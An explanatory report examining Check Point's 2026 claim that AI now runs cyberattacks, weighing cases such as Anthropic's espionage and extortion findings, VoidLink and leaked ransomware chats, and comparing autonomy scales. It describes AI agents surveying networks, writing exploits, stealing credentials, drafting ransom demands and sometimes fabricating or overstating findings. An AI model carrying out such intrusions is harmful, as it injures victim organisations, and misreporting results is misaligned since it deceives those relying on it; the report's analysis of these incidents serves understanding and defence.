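# Check Point's 2026 report that AI now carries out cyberattacks with minimal human help, and the evidence for it

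## What the report says and what it rests on

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* is a 55-page survey of AI's role in computer crime and espionage, the second in an annual series. Its central claim is that AI, which used to help attackers prepare for break-ins, now carries them out with little human direction. Check Point Research is the research arm of Check Point Software Technologies, a Tel Aviv company that sells security products to more than 100,000 organisations.

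Check Point published the report on 13 July 2026 and posted a summary on its research site the next day. Trade sites covered the report within days, and more coverage followed in August. That month, Brejlová reported the claim on the Czech technology site Lupa.cz in *Umělá inteligence už útočníkům nepomáhá jen s přípravou útoků, sama je provádí*, which means roughly that AI no longer just helps attackers prepare attacks but carries them out itself.

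### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer system and whatever the attacker does there afterwards. The attacker usually starts with reconnaissance, finding out which of an organisation's systems can be reached from the internet and which of those look weak. The attacker then gets in, often with a stolen password or through a vulnerability, which is a software flaw that lets an outsider in. Working code that uses such a flaw is called an exploit. The first machine breached seldom holds anything valuable, so the attacker moves through the network, mapping it, collecting more passwords and gaining administrators' rights. The attacker steals data late in the intrusion. Criminals who want a ransom often encrypt the victim's files as well.

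The ransomware group The Gentlemen, whose internal chats leaked in May 2026, worked in this order, with people carrying out every step and messaging each other as they went. According to Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026), members got in through firewalls and remote-access devices, or bought access from a broker. They explored the network, gained administrator rights and switched off security software. Then they spread through the network, copied data in bulk and finally released the program that encrypts everything.

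### AI that prepares and AI that runs

A language model on its own produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands on a computer, read the results and choose its next step. Claude Code, an agent that the AI company Anthropic makes for programmers, appears in most of the cases that Check Point collects. After a person types an instruction, the agent may run many commands before it answers. A session is one continuous stretch of this work.

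Attackers can use AI to prepare, for example by having a chatbot write a fraudulent email or a program that steals passwords. Once the program works, the AI has no further role. Check Point Research calls this by far the more common pattern in malware, and notes that the finished product behaves like any other malicious program. An AI agent can also run the attack, executing commands on the victim's machines during the intrusion and deciding what to do next based on what it finds there. A person may still choose the target and check in occasionally, but no longer types every command.

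Some malware falls in between. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported LAMEHUG, a Russian-linked program that got its commands by querying a language model while running on the victim's machine. PromptLock is ransomware built on the same idea. Check Point Research regards both as closer to proofs of concept than to tools attackers use at scale.

### The claim in Check Point's words

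In the report's introduction, Lotem Finkelstein, the vice president in charge of Check Point Research, writes that AI "has crossed into the live attack chain". A year earlier, the company had described AI as a "force multiplier" that made existing techniques faster and cheaper. As evidence of the change, Finkelstein cites intrusions the company documented in which AI worked autonomously, with "thousands of commands across dozens of sessions with minimal human direction". Finkelstein also cites a piece of malware that one developer produced in under a week, and criminal groups that breached government agencies with AI "as the primary operator rather than a background assistant". Check Point Research puts the claim more bluntly in its web summary, writing that AI once helped attackers prepare and now runs the operation.

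The headline claim takes up little of the report. Three of the four main chapters cover other subjects: attacks on AI systems, forged voices and faces, and the confidential data that employees paste into chatbots. The claim appears in the remaining chapter, on AI-powered attacks, which also covers malware writing, phishing kits for sale and the hunt for vulnerabilities. The section on the claim, "AI as a live attack operator", is on pages 11 and 12.

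Not everyone at Check Point ranks it first, either. Fred Streefland, who wrote the closing chapter for heads of corporate security, calls vulnerability research the "most important element" of the attack chapter, because AI shortens the time defenders have to install a fix. The chapter on products ranks pace first.

### Whose cases they are

For the intrusions in the part on AI as a live attack operator, the report links to sources other than Check Point's own investigations, although the phrase "We documented" suggests that Check Point's investigators worked on the cases themselves.

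| Case | Who published it | AI's part, as Check Point relays it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked espionage against about 30 organisations | Anthropic, November 2025 | 80–90% of the tactical work |
| Breach of nine Mexican government agencies | Gambit Security, April 2026 | Breaking in, exploring networks, analysing stolen data |
| Bissa Scanner, a mass theft of login details | The DFIR Report, April 2026 | Reading and refining the attacker's code, ranking targets |
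| Theft of a database in under an hour | Sysdig | The work after entry |
| Break-ins to FortiGate firewalls in several countries | An independent researcher, February 2026 | Help at multiple stages |

The report links to Check Point's own research twice, on pages 11 and 12. One link leads to its study of VoidLink, attack software that a developer built with AI, which is an example of AI being used to prepare for attacks. The other accompanies a paragraph on RAPTOR, a public tool from legitimate security researchers that turns Claude Code into an agent for both attack and defence. This paragraph shows that such tools are available but describes no intrusion.

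Check Point is open about where the cases come from. Its press release gives the Mexican figures "according to industry reports" (Check Point, 2026), and its blog post on the findings lists Gambit Security first among its sources. One could also read "documented" loosely, as "compiled". Surveys of this kind are useful, but Check Point's adds no independent evidence for any of the five cases. Its account of the espionage campaign, for example, rests on the same evidence as Anthropic's.

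The wording of the introduction is also stronger than the cases support. "Thousands of commands across dozens of sessions" fits only the Mexican breach, which involved 5,317 commands in 34 sessions. The chapter gives no counts for the other intrusions. The "criminal groups" that breached government agencies seem to be the same case, in which the attacker was one person. Check Point Research places the AI in Bissa Scanner "one step back from exploitation", so that case shows AI close to an attack but not running one. Check Point Research also warns that Anthropic released no indicators of compromise for the espionage campaign. These are the technical traces (network addresses, file fingerprints) that let outsiders check whether an attack took place.

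Finkelstein also writes that the chapters rest on telemetry, meaning data that Check Point's products send back from customers' systems. One series in the report tracks malicious text aimed at AI systems, where detections of long passages rose about fivefold between March and May 2026. Another tracks employees' use of chatbots, where the share of prompts that expose sensitive data rose from 2% to 4%. The report gives no count of intrusions run by an AI agent and no estimate of their share of all intrusions. Five outside cases can show that such intrusions have happened, but not that they have become the normal way to attack, which a sentence like "it now runs the operation" is bound to suggest.

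The company's language had changed quickly. In January 2026, Check Point Research's *Cyber Security Report 2026* (2026) still described AI as a "force multiplier" that accelerated familiar techniques. In a press statement that week, Check Point (2026) quoted Finkelstein on "early signs of autonomous techniques emerging". Anthropic's espionage case was already two months old by then, so it cannot explain why the company went from reporting early signs to saying that AI had crossed the threshold. The more likely reason is the FortiGate campaign, the Mexican breach and Bissa Scanner, which all became public between February and April.

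### VoidLink

Check Point's researchers investigated some of the chapter's cases themselves. Their two full case studies, VoidLink and The Gentlemen, are about preparing for attacks. So are the brief mentions of their earlier work on the ransomware group FunkSec and the North Korean group KONNI, which used AI to help write malware.

VoidLink is command-and-control software for Linux. After a break-in, it gives the attacker a hidden, lasting connection to the compromised computer and more than 30 add-ons for working there. Check Point Research found the first samples in December 2025. Its initial report, *VoidLink*, credited the software to developers with "a high level of technical expertise" who knew several programming languages and operating system internals well. The code looked like months of work by a team.

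The developer then mistakenly left a server directory open, exposing the source code, the planning documents and a set of helper files from TRAE, a commercial programming environment with a built-in AI agent. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), a second account dated 20 January, uses these files to reconstruct how the software was developed.

The developer seems to have started in late November 2025 with a general description and a small existing code base. The AI used these to draw up an architecture, coding rules and a schedule that set aside 30 weeks of engineering for three teams that did not exist. It then wrote the code in stages, with tests at the end of each. The earliest planning document is dated 27 November, and a test file from 4 December, a week later, records a working program of more than 88,000 lines.

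This is good evidence, better than most of what the chapter offers. The recovered code follows the recovered rules so closely that coincidence seems unlikely. The researchers also repeated the process by giving the plans to a model in the same programming environment, and it began to produce code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content. It is less certain that a single person was behind VoidLink. The researchers call it likely, but they did not have the full record of what the developer typed.

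That person set at least the aim and the initial design and, judging by the researchers' own rerun, also did the testing, fitted the parts together and corrected the specifications. The researchers describe VoidLink as a demonstration of what AI does "in the hands of capable developers", and they state outright that it was "not a fully AI-orchestrated attack". Their case covers only VoidLink's development and includes no attack. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, found that intruders it tracks as UAT-9921 had installed VoidLink after entering systems at technology and financial firms. Talos could not rule out that this activity was part of an authorised security exercise.

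Nothing in VoidLink's finished code revealed that AI had been involved, so the report advises analysts to assume AI had a part in attackers' tools "by default rather than wait to find proof of it". This may be a sensible working assumption for defenders, but it doesn't help measure how common AI-written tools are, because analysts would count a tool with no trace of AI the same as one full of traces. VoidLink does show that any count of proven cases will be too low, by an unknown amount.

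### The Gentlemen

The Gentlemen offer ransomware as a service. A core group builds and maintains the encrypting software, and affiliates use it in their own break-ins and keep 90% of the proceeds. The Gentlemen appeared around mid-2025 and listed about 332 victims in the first five months of 2026. On 4 May 2026 the group's administrator admitted that an internal database had leaked, and the next day someone offered the data for $10,000. Check Point Research obtained a 44-megabyte sample, which included chats between nine accounts. The full set was about 16 gigabytes, according to the seller's screenshot.

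AI comes up often in these chats, nearly always as a programming aid. The administrator built the group's management panel in three days with AI-assisted coding. He told affiliates to look up technical details with a chatbot before asking in the channel, and members discussed which models they liked. The most ambitious idea was to run a model on the group's own hardware to search stolen data for anything valuable. One member wrote, "I have no idea how to do that, but I think it's possible," and the group never carried it out.

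People still carried out the break-ins. The researchers call the group's method a "human‑operated ransomware playbook", and the chats show the administrator encrypting a victim's systems himself. In a shorter post on the leak, Check Point says the group has invented no new techniques and ranks it the second most active ransomware operation in the world in 2026, but the annual report describes the same group as "mid-tier".

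The Gentlemen were one of the busiest groups in the business in the year AI supposedly took over the work, yet their members still did their own breaking in. Their high ranking makes this harder to explain as a sign that they lagged behind other groups. It counts against reading the report to mean that AI now runs attacks in general, but the evidence is limited because the sample is under 1% of the leaked data and comes from a single group.

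In its July report, Check Point Research quotes the administrator as cautioning fellow members that "you still need to understand what you are doing". The same words appear without quotation marks in the May paper, where the researchers summarize his view that AI speeds up coding but that one has to be able to guide and correct the code it produces. The phrasing is therefore probably Check Point's. The idea appears to be his, but it concerns writing software rather than breaking into networks.

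### The limits Check Point states

The researchers are more careful in the body of the report than in its opening lines. They call the attack techniques "mostly familiar" and say AI now does in minutes, and for less money, what used to take a skilled attacker hours or days. AI makes a skilled attacker faster, they write, but "doesn't replace the judgment a human still needs" to use the tool well. Even the attackers they consider most dangerous are people who have worked out how to orchestrate AI across several stages, which takes human work. The chapter on products describes AI handling things "between check-ins", which implies that a person still checks on it.

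Finkelstein also admits in the introduction that, in most of the cases, the AI's role was exposed by the attacker's mistake or the AI company's monitoring, and that the victims had not noticed it. The known cases therefore come mostly from attackers who left a server open or used a commercial service whose owner was watching. A careful attacker running a model on private hardware would be in neither group. Check Point Research doubts that there are many such attackers, because criminals who try self-hosting report poor results and high costs, but that is also an inference from forum talk. The report gives no way to tell whether the hidden cases are few or very many.

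### What Check Point sells

The chapter after the four main ones matches each risk to a Check Point product. It says, "Attackers are running AI as an operator," and then presents ThreatCloud AI, the company's threat-prevention system, as working at the same speed for the defence. Streefland tells security chiefs that they can succeed with the report's insights "and the suggested Check Point products". Check Point therefore benefits if readers believe that attacks now move too fast for people to handle. Other organisations published the cases first, so this interest is no reason to reject them, but it is a reason to check whether they support the report's adjectives.

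Sophos, a competitor with the same incentives, makes a more sober assessment. Its *AI Security 2026* (2026) draws on the company's incident casework and on observations from more than 625,000 customers. It finds that AI lets attackers and defenders "move faster through familiar operations", and that evidence of entirely new kinds of attack is "limited rather than absent". The two companies do not strictly disagree, because Sophos is writing about what attacks consist of and Check Point about who or what carries them out, and an AI agent could run an entirely conventional intrusion. Still, Sophos' summary leaves the impression that AI is speeding up attackers' work, and Check Point's that AI is taking it over.

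### From the report to the headlines

The claim became stronger as it spread, in large part because of Check Point itself. The report says the barrier of expertise for attackers is "compressing steadily". In the press release, Finkelstein says it "is disappearing". Then, in the Lupa.cz article, Brejlová quotes Jiří Kohout, a security specialist at Check Point, as saying that attackers no longer need the technical knowledge that used to set capable ones apart. The report contradicts him, both in its remark about human judgement and in the warning it attributes to The Gentlemen's administrator. VoidLink is also evidence against his claim, since by Check Point's own account its maker was a capable developer.

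The claim about scope changed in a similar way. The researchers found AI "playing a role in nearly every stage" of an attack, but the page where readers can download the report, Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026), calls AI a "live attack operator across every major stage".

Journalists mostly repeated what they were given. Davison (2026), in *AI crosses from assistant to operator in cyberattacks*, follows the press release almost word for word. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026) repeats the central claim but leaves out the familiar techniques and the need for judgement. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Is Running Cyber Attacks, Says Report*, describes AI as "running whole operations". Brejlová also mentions none of the limits, and she turns the 34 sessions of the Mexican breach into 34 phases of attack,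 which makes it sound far more elaborate. Although her headline implies that AI no longer just helps, she writes that Claude Code *helped* the attacker get into systems.

Other articles were more exact. *AI now runs parts of cyber attacks, Check Point says* (Lagonsin, 2026) limits the claim to "parts of" attacks, which is close to what the evidence supports. Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers*, an article of 12 August that also ran as THE Journal's *Check Point Researchers* (2026), reported that the techniques are often familiar, quoted the warning about understanding what you are doing, and concluded that AI does not remove the need for expertise.

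Check Point's case study of the Mexican breach reports 5,317 commands, 34 sessions and 1,088 instructions that the attacker typed. The press release gives the numbers of commands and sessions, as do Davison and Brejlová, but they all omit the number of instructions, the only one of the three figures that measures what the human did.

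## What "minimal human help" can mean

The number of instructions the attacker in the Mexican breach typed to the AI agent doesn't measure how much the attacker decided. One instruction may only tell the agent to carry on, while another names the next organisation to break into. "Minimal human direction" could describe an attacker who sends hundreds of instructions to carry on or one who sends a few that settle important decisions.

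### Degrees of involvement

A person and an AI can divide an attack between them in roughly five ways.

| Degree | What the person does | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Carries out the whole attack | Answers questions, writes code |
| Approval of each step | Accepts or rejects every command before it runs | Proposes commands and executes the accepted ones |
| Approval of the main decisions | Chooses at a few points, such as whether to start stealing data | Plans and executes everything in between |
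| Supervision | Watches, and can step in | Carries on without waiting for anyone |
| End-to-end autonomy | Launches the attack, then does nothing until the result | Everything between the launch and the result |

An attacker who approves every step can attack only as fast as a person can read and type. Letting the agent act without approval removes that limit, and one attacker can then run several attacks at a time.

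Lists like this are much older than language models. Sheridan and colleagues laid the foundation with a ten-level scale in 1978, according to *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024). Parasuraman and colleagues later drew up a ten-level list, which *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) reproduces. At level 5 of that list, the computer acts only if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto, at level 7 the computer acts and then reports, and at level 8 it reports only if asked. An attacker could be in regular contact with an agent at any of these four levels, but could stop an action beforehand only at levels 5 and 6.

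### Scales for cyber operations

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) proposed six levels of autonomy for security work, modelled on the car industry's standard for self-driving. Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which develops an AI agent for security testing. At level 0 a person works without tools, and at level 1 with ordinary ones. At level 2 the AI suggests a plan and the person carries it out. A level 3 system can complete an attack sequence in a well-defined setting but needs help with anything unusual, and a level 4 system handles the whole job with minimal human intervention. Level 5 needs no human under any conditions, and in June 2025 Mayoral-Vilches knew of no system that had reached it.

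A system does not qualify for level 5 if a person can veto the AI's work at any point, even in a later review. Mayoral-Vilches applies this test to XBOW, an AI system that looks for weaknesses in companies' software with their permission. XBOW's maker advertised it as needing "no human input", but the maker's security team checked its findings before submitting them.

The scale fits testers better than it fits criminals. Level 4 differs from level 3 partly because the AI also helps to fix the weaknesses it finds, which an intruder has no reason to do. An agent that planned and carried out an entire break-in alone but repaired nothing would meet the same criteria as a level 3 system.

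*AI Malware*, from the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, sets out five levels of maturity for attackers' use of AI. Level 4 keeps a human in the loop, while level 5 has "no human oversight". The company places the espionage case Anthropic reported at level 4, the only example it found there, and reports no verified case at level 5. The lower levels partly measure how seriously attackers have adopted AI, rather than how much humans are involved. The malware programs PromptLock and LAMEHUG work in much the same way, but Recorded Future puts PromptLock at level 1 because it came from an academic project, and LAMEHUG at level 3 because spies apparently used it.

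Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge* has three categories. In an AI-generated attack, a person uses something the AI produced, such as a script. In an AI-augmented attack, the AI contributes while the attack is running. In an AI-orchestrated attack, the AI performs the actions and the human is "a passenger setting the destination". Sophos puts the Mexican breach in both the first and third categories, since AI wrote tools for the attacker and also carried out parts of the intrusion. It adds that an attacker may break in by hand and then leave the rest to an agent. One label for a whole attack can therefore mislead. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, raises the same difficulty for AI agents in business, asking whether one system might merit different autonomy levels for different actions.

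The highest level also differs between the scales. In Sophos' highest category, a person still sets the goal and keeps some oversight. Recorded Future's has no oversight, and Mayoral-Vilches' rules out even the power to veto. Check Point's "minimal human direction" would reach the top of Sophos' scale but not the other two. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) uses both "fully autonomous" and "minimal human oversight" to describe the highest level of its scale for defenders.

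The level of autonomy an agent was given also doesn't show what it could have done. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent of fixed ability, and attackers have the same choice. An attacker might closely supervise a very capable agent for fear of detection, or carelessly let a weak one run unattended and achieve nothing.

### Four ways to measure it

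Published accounts of attacks seldom give a level on any scale. MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of techniques that many investigators use, has no entry for an AI that directs an attack without human intervention (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). The attackers in the espionage case used 30 of the catalogued techniques, about as many as each of dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk. The case stood out because an agent linked the techniques together, which a list of techniques does not record. Investigators have to look for other numbers, and four are available.

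**Commands per instruction** is the number of commands the agent executed divided by the number of instructions the attacker typed. In the Mexican breach, it was about five. The ratio measures how much the agent does between instructions, but it gives every instruction the same weight. It also counts a command that lists the files in a folder the same as one that scans thousands of computers. Repeated failed attempts also raise the ratio.

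**The share of the work done by AI** is the measure behind the best-known figure in this field, the 80 to 90 percent in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). People who repeat the figure disagree about what it is a share of. Check Point Research describes it as a share of the tactical work, and the *International AI Safety Report* as a share of the effort. Recorded Future describes the remainder as "10% human intervention at some decision points", but a person could put in a tenth of the effort and still make every important decision.

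The AI's share of the work can also rise while the human does the same amount. Suppose an attacker works for one hour and the AI does work that would take a person nine hours, so the AI's share is 90%. If the AI then scans twice as many systems, its share rises to about 95%, even though the attacker still works for one hour.

**The number of human decision points** comes closer to what most people mean by human direction. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated defence, gives the number as four to six for the espionage campaign. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which studies agents in another field, refines the idea by measuring the number of human interventions in completed tasks and the proportion of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* interventions. With *k* set to zero, this proportion would be the success rate of end-to-end autonomy. Calculating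 it for attacks would require data on failures, but published cases are mostly attacks that at least partly succeeded.

A count of human decisions is more informative when the total number of decisions is also known. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), on AI in chemistry laboratories, proposes the ratio $R_H = N_{gate}/N_{decision}$, where $N_{gate}$ is the number of points at which a human must act and $N_{decision}$ is the number of consequential decisions in the whole workflow. The ratio excludes routine actions, but someone still has to judge which decisions are consequential. It also weights those decisions equally, so choosing a victim counts no more than choosing a folder. Session logs don't record decisions that the attacker made elsewhere before opening the session.

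**The length of unattended running** is the time an agent works between one human action and the next. *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (2026), a framework for companies that want to measure their own use of AI, counts only the time when the agent is active, so a program left idle overnight adds nothing to the score. The score rises with the logarithm of autonomous activity, which keeps a single 20-hour run from dominating the result. Active hours can still be a misleading measure of autonomy, because an ordinary scanning program can run for weeks without making a single choice. Mayoral-Vilches argues that hours of work on one goal do not amount to autonomy. A faster model would also finish the same work sooner and so appear less autonomous. Someone may also have been watching the agent even if the logs contain no human input.

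### Two invented attacks

The measures can contradict each other, as two invented attacks show. In each attack, an agent runs all 1,000 commands, each command takes six seconds, and there are 20 consequential decisions. In Attack A, a human gives the agent 200 instructions, but 195 of them are just "continue" and only five convey a decision. In Attack B, a human gives only ten instructions, but uses each one to pick a target or decide what to steal.

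| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | More autonomous by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands per instruction | 5 | 100 | B |
| Share of commands executed by AI | 100% | 100% | Neither |
| Consequential decisions made by the human | 5 of 20 | 10 of 20 | A |
| Average unattended run | 30 seconds | 10 minutes | B |

The attacker in B made twice as many decisions as the attacker in A, even though B had 20 times as many commands per instruction. Judging by that ratio alone would wrongly rank B as the more autonomous attack.

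Attack A's log would be the same whether or not the attacker read the agent's results before typing each "continue". If the attacker did read them, there were 195 chances to stop the attack, and Mayoral-Vilches would call that human involvement. Otherwise, the attacker wasn't supervising the agent at all. Even the full text of the instructions may therefore not show how closely someone was in charge.

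### Inside the attack and around it

All four measures cover only the period between the launch and the result. People also make choices before and after it. They build the system or set it up, pay for the model, choose the victims, and later sell, read or otherwise use what the agent has stolen.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes this division in many of the operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. AI executed or coordinated most of the attacks, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one Russian espionage operation, the person stepped in mainly to refine the workflows that the agents followed. A count of human decisions made during a break-in could miss that work entirely. Getting access to the AI can also be part of the crime. One attacker used a stolen key to an AI service to run further attacks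 for about three weeks at someone else's expense.

A weakness of this definition is that an attacker could meet it just by making the same decisions earlier. The attacker in Attack B could write all ten choices into a file before the launch, listing the targets and the kinds of data to take. Nobody would then act until the result came in, so Attack B would count as end-to-end autonomous even though its attacker had decided just as much as before. The change would not be trivial, though, because the attacker would have to choose without seeing what the agent found, and the agent would have to handle alone anything the file didn't cover.

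So AI can carry out every step of an attack while still depending on people for the attack's purpose. How the steps are carried out largely determines how fast the attack goes and how many attacks one person can run, while the decisions surrounding them determine who gets hurt and whether the attacker gains anything. A claim that AI "runs the operation" could refer to the steps or the decisions, and there is usually much better evidence that AI carries out the steps.

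### The position in early 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguished semi-autonomous attacks from those that are autonomous from end to end. In February it described at least one real incident, the espionage case Anthropic reported, as semi-autonomous, "with humans intervening only at critical decision points". It added: "Fully autonomous end-to-end attacks, however, have not been reported."

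The experts attributed this to agents being unreliable over long sequences of steps. In research settings, agents executed irrelevant commands, lost track of the operation's state and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. People therefore still supplied the strategy, broke the work into manageable pieces and stepped in when something went wrong. The same pages also make the stronger claim that AI systems "cannot yet execute" cyberattacks "autonomously". A lack of reports is weak evidence for that claim, since undetected attacks produce no reports. The laboratory failures are better evidence, but they show only what the tested models did, and most tests covered isolated skills rather than whole attacks.

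Both statements were out of date before the end of the year. In July the AI company Hugging Face disclosed an accidental breach that AI agents had carried out from start to finish. According to *BlueSTAR*, the agents were models under evaluation. People had started the evaluation, but it seems nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a victim or wanted anything from its systems. In November, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reported a deliberate attack that was also fully automated.

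## What AI companies saw in their own accounts

Anthropic could report the espionage case because the attackers used accounts for Claude, its language model, and a company that runs a model can read what users type and what the model produces. An agent like Claude Code leaves a fuller record than a chatbot does, because the model has to receive the result of one command before it can choose the next. The company can therefore follow much of an intrusion step by step, including the attempts that failed.

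An AI company's records cover only what passed through its own model. The company can't see what an attacker did by hand, what the victim's computers recorded or what became of the stolen data. It also can't see work the attacker gave to a competitor's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that some attackers use several models in one operation.

AI companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have reasons both to publicize and to withhold them. Reporting a break-in carried out with Claude is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it also helps market Claude as capable.

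### The extortion case of August 2025

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the criminal in its first detailed case used Claude Code to steal data, then threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. Anthropic calls this attacker GTG-2002 (GTG stands for "generative threat group", its label for attackers who misuse AI). The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

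The attacker gave Claude a file of standing instructions about preferred methods. Within those preferences, Claude decided how to get into networks and which data to take. It studied the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes asking for between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. For each victim, it drew up a plan with other ways to make money, such as selling the data or blackmailing the people named in the data.

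What to steal and how much to demand are among the most consequential decisions in an extortion. Yet when Anthropic compared this case with the espionage campaign in November, it wrote that humans had been "very much still in the loop, directing the operations". Both descriptions could be accurate, since someone who gives the AI instructions throughout an attack may still accept whatever ransom it suggests. Anthropic didn't say how many instructions or commands there were, so readers can't tell how often the attacker overruled Claude.

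Anthropic also didn't say whether anyone paid a ransom. It may not know, because a Bitcoin payment wouldn't pass through Claude. The ransom notes and plans it published are simulations that its staff created based on the real files. It shared the technical traces of the attack only with partners and authorities.

The same report describes a criminal who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 a package and apparently couldn't build or repair its core parts without Claude. VoidLink's maker also used AI for preparation but was a capable developer, so AI evidently helps both skilled and unskilled people.

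### The espionage campaign

Anthropic noticed the second operation in mid-September 2025. It spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them, and published a report on 13 November. It attributed the operation with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

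The attackers targeted about 30 organisations: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions" but named no victims and gave no exact number. Most of the attacks therefore seem to have failed, which people often leave out when they repeat the story.

Before the campaign, people built a program that assigned tasks to several instances of Claude Code and tracked their progress. To start an attack, a person entered a target. Claude then surveyed the target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote an exploit and tested it. It then stopped and reported, and a person decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and worked out which systems they opened, while people authorised their use on the more sensitive ones. Claude also searched databases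 and sorted the contents by their value to an intelligence service, and a person approved what to take.

Anthropic gives typical times for two of these stages. Finding and exploiting a vulnerability took Claude 1 to 4 hours and the person 2 to 10 minutes. Extracting a database took Claude 2 to 6 hours and the person 5 to 20 minutes. If Claude's shortest times coincided with the person's shortest, and its longest with the person's longest, people accounted for roughly 3 to 5% of the working time in these stages.

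Anthropic estimated that humans made decisions at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". Each campaign began with one target, so 30 complete campaigns would have needed 120 to 180 human decisions. The real total was probably lower, because an attack that failed early would not have reached the later approvals. Even so, humans supervised the operation a good deal more than people assume when they apply the estimate to all the campaigns together.

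### Where the 80 to 90% comes from

Anthropic estimated that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort and the AI the rest, based on the pace of the attack, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At the attack's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second, which is too fast for anyone to have approved them one at a time. But a percentage can't be calculated from the request rate alone, and Anthropic published no calculation.

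Anthropic also wrote in its full report that AI performed 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work, but in its web summary that AI performed 80 to 90% of "the campaign". The narrower claim is easier to defend, because the campaign presumably includes building the framework, which people did. The web summary also originally gave the speed as thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day.

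Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic didn't give an error rate or say how much time the checking took. Its records would not include checks people made outside Claude, so its estimate of the human share of the work may be too low.

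The records also stop before the espionage ended. Anthropic found signs that, after the first intrusions, the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term work that the company could not observe.

### The dispute

Security researchers objected to the report within days. One consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". The most common objection was that it lacked indicators of compromise. Without them, Toby Murray explained in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, other organisations attacked with the same tools or from the same computers had no way to recognise that they were victims too.

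The British researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint and added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing defences can detect them. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, replied in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. He said it didn't want to release them to the general public. The recipients could compare the indicators with their own records, while everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's account.

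Beaumont's point about familiar techniques is fair, but it doesn't affect the main claim. Anthropic had itself written that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. It considered the attack new because an AI agent had chosen and operated those tools.

Others doubted that the agent could have done so much. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can". He also asked why the models gave attackers what they wanted 90% of the time, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. But Anthropic's 90% figure was the AI's share of the work, which can be that high even when an attack fails. Daniel Card, another researcher, dismissed the report as "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

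Some of the sceptics' reasons came from researchers' experience that agents could not yet complete tasks with many steps without human help, and that they automated attacks little better than decades-old tools. That was a reasonable view of the models of 2025, and it fits Anthropic's account better than the critics seem to have thought, because Klein said that people did help. He told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and took intensive human work. Claude also waited for a person to review its list of a target's systems before it began testing them. Klein estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI, "but you still need a human operator", and he described it as neither fully automatic nor fully agentic.

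Klein's evidence for the Chinese connection is also relevant to how autonomous the AI was. The group worked mostly from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to do nothing on one Chinese holiday. An AI agent can run at any hour, so if its activity largely stopped when the staff went home, it probably couldn't get far without them, or they didn't trust it to work unsupervised.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but listed what was still unknown, including how often humans had to intervene, where the model had made things up, and which tasks AI had actually sped up compared with ordinary tools. Anthropic's report covers the first only roughly and the other two hardly at all. Hers is the hardest of the criticisms to dismiss, because it applies even if every event in the report happened as described.

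Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why a Chinese state group that could use a private model would choose an American service whose owner was likely to notice. She suggested that the group wanted publicity, as a message to Washington. A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the job. Anthropic later caught suspected Russian state spies using Claude too, which makes this explanation more likely.

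### 832 banned accounts

Anthropic published both of these cases because they were exceptional. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic published a broader analysis of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized each account's activity and matched the techniques in the summaries to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. The telecoms company Verizon also used some of the results in its annual study of data breaches.

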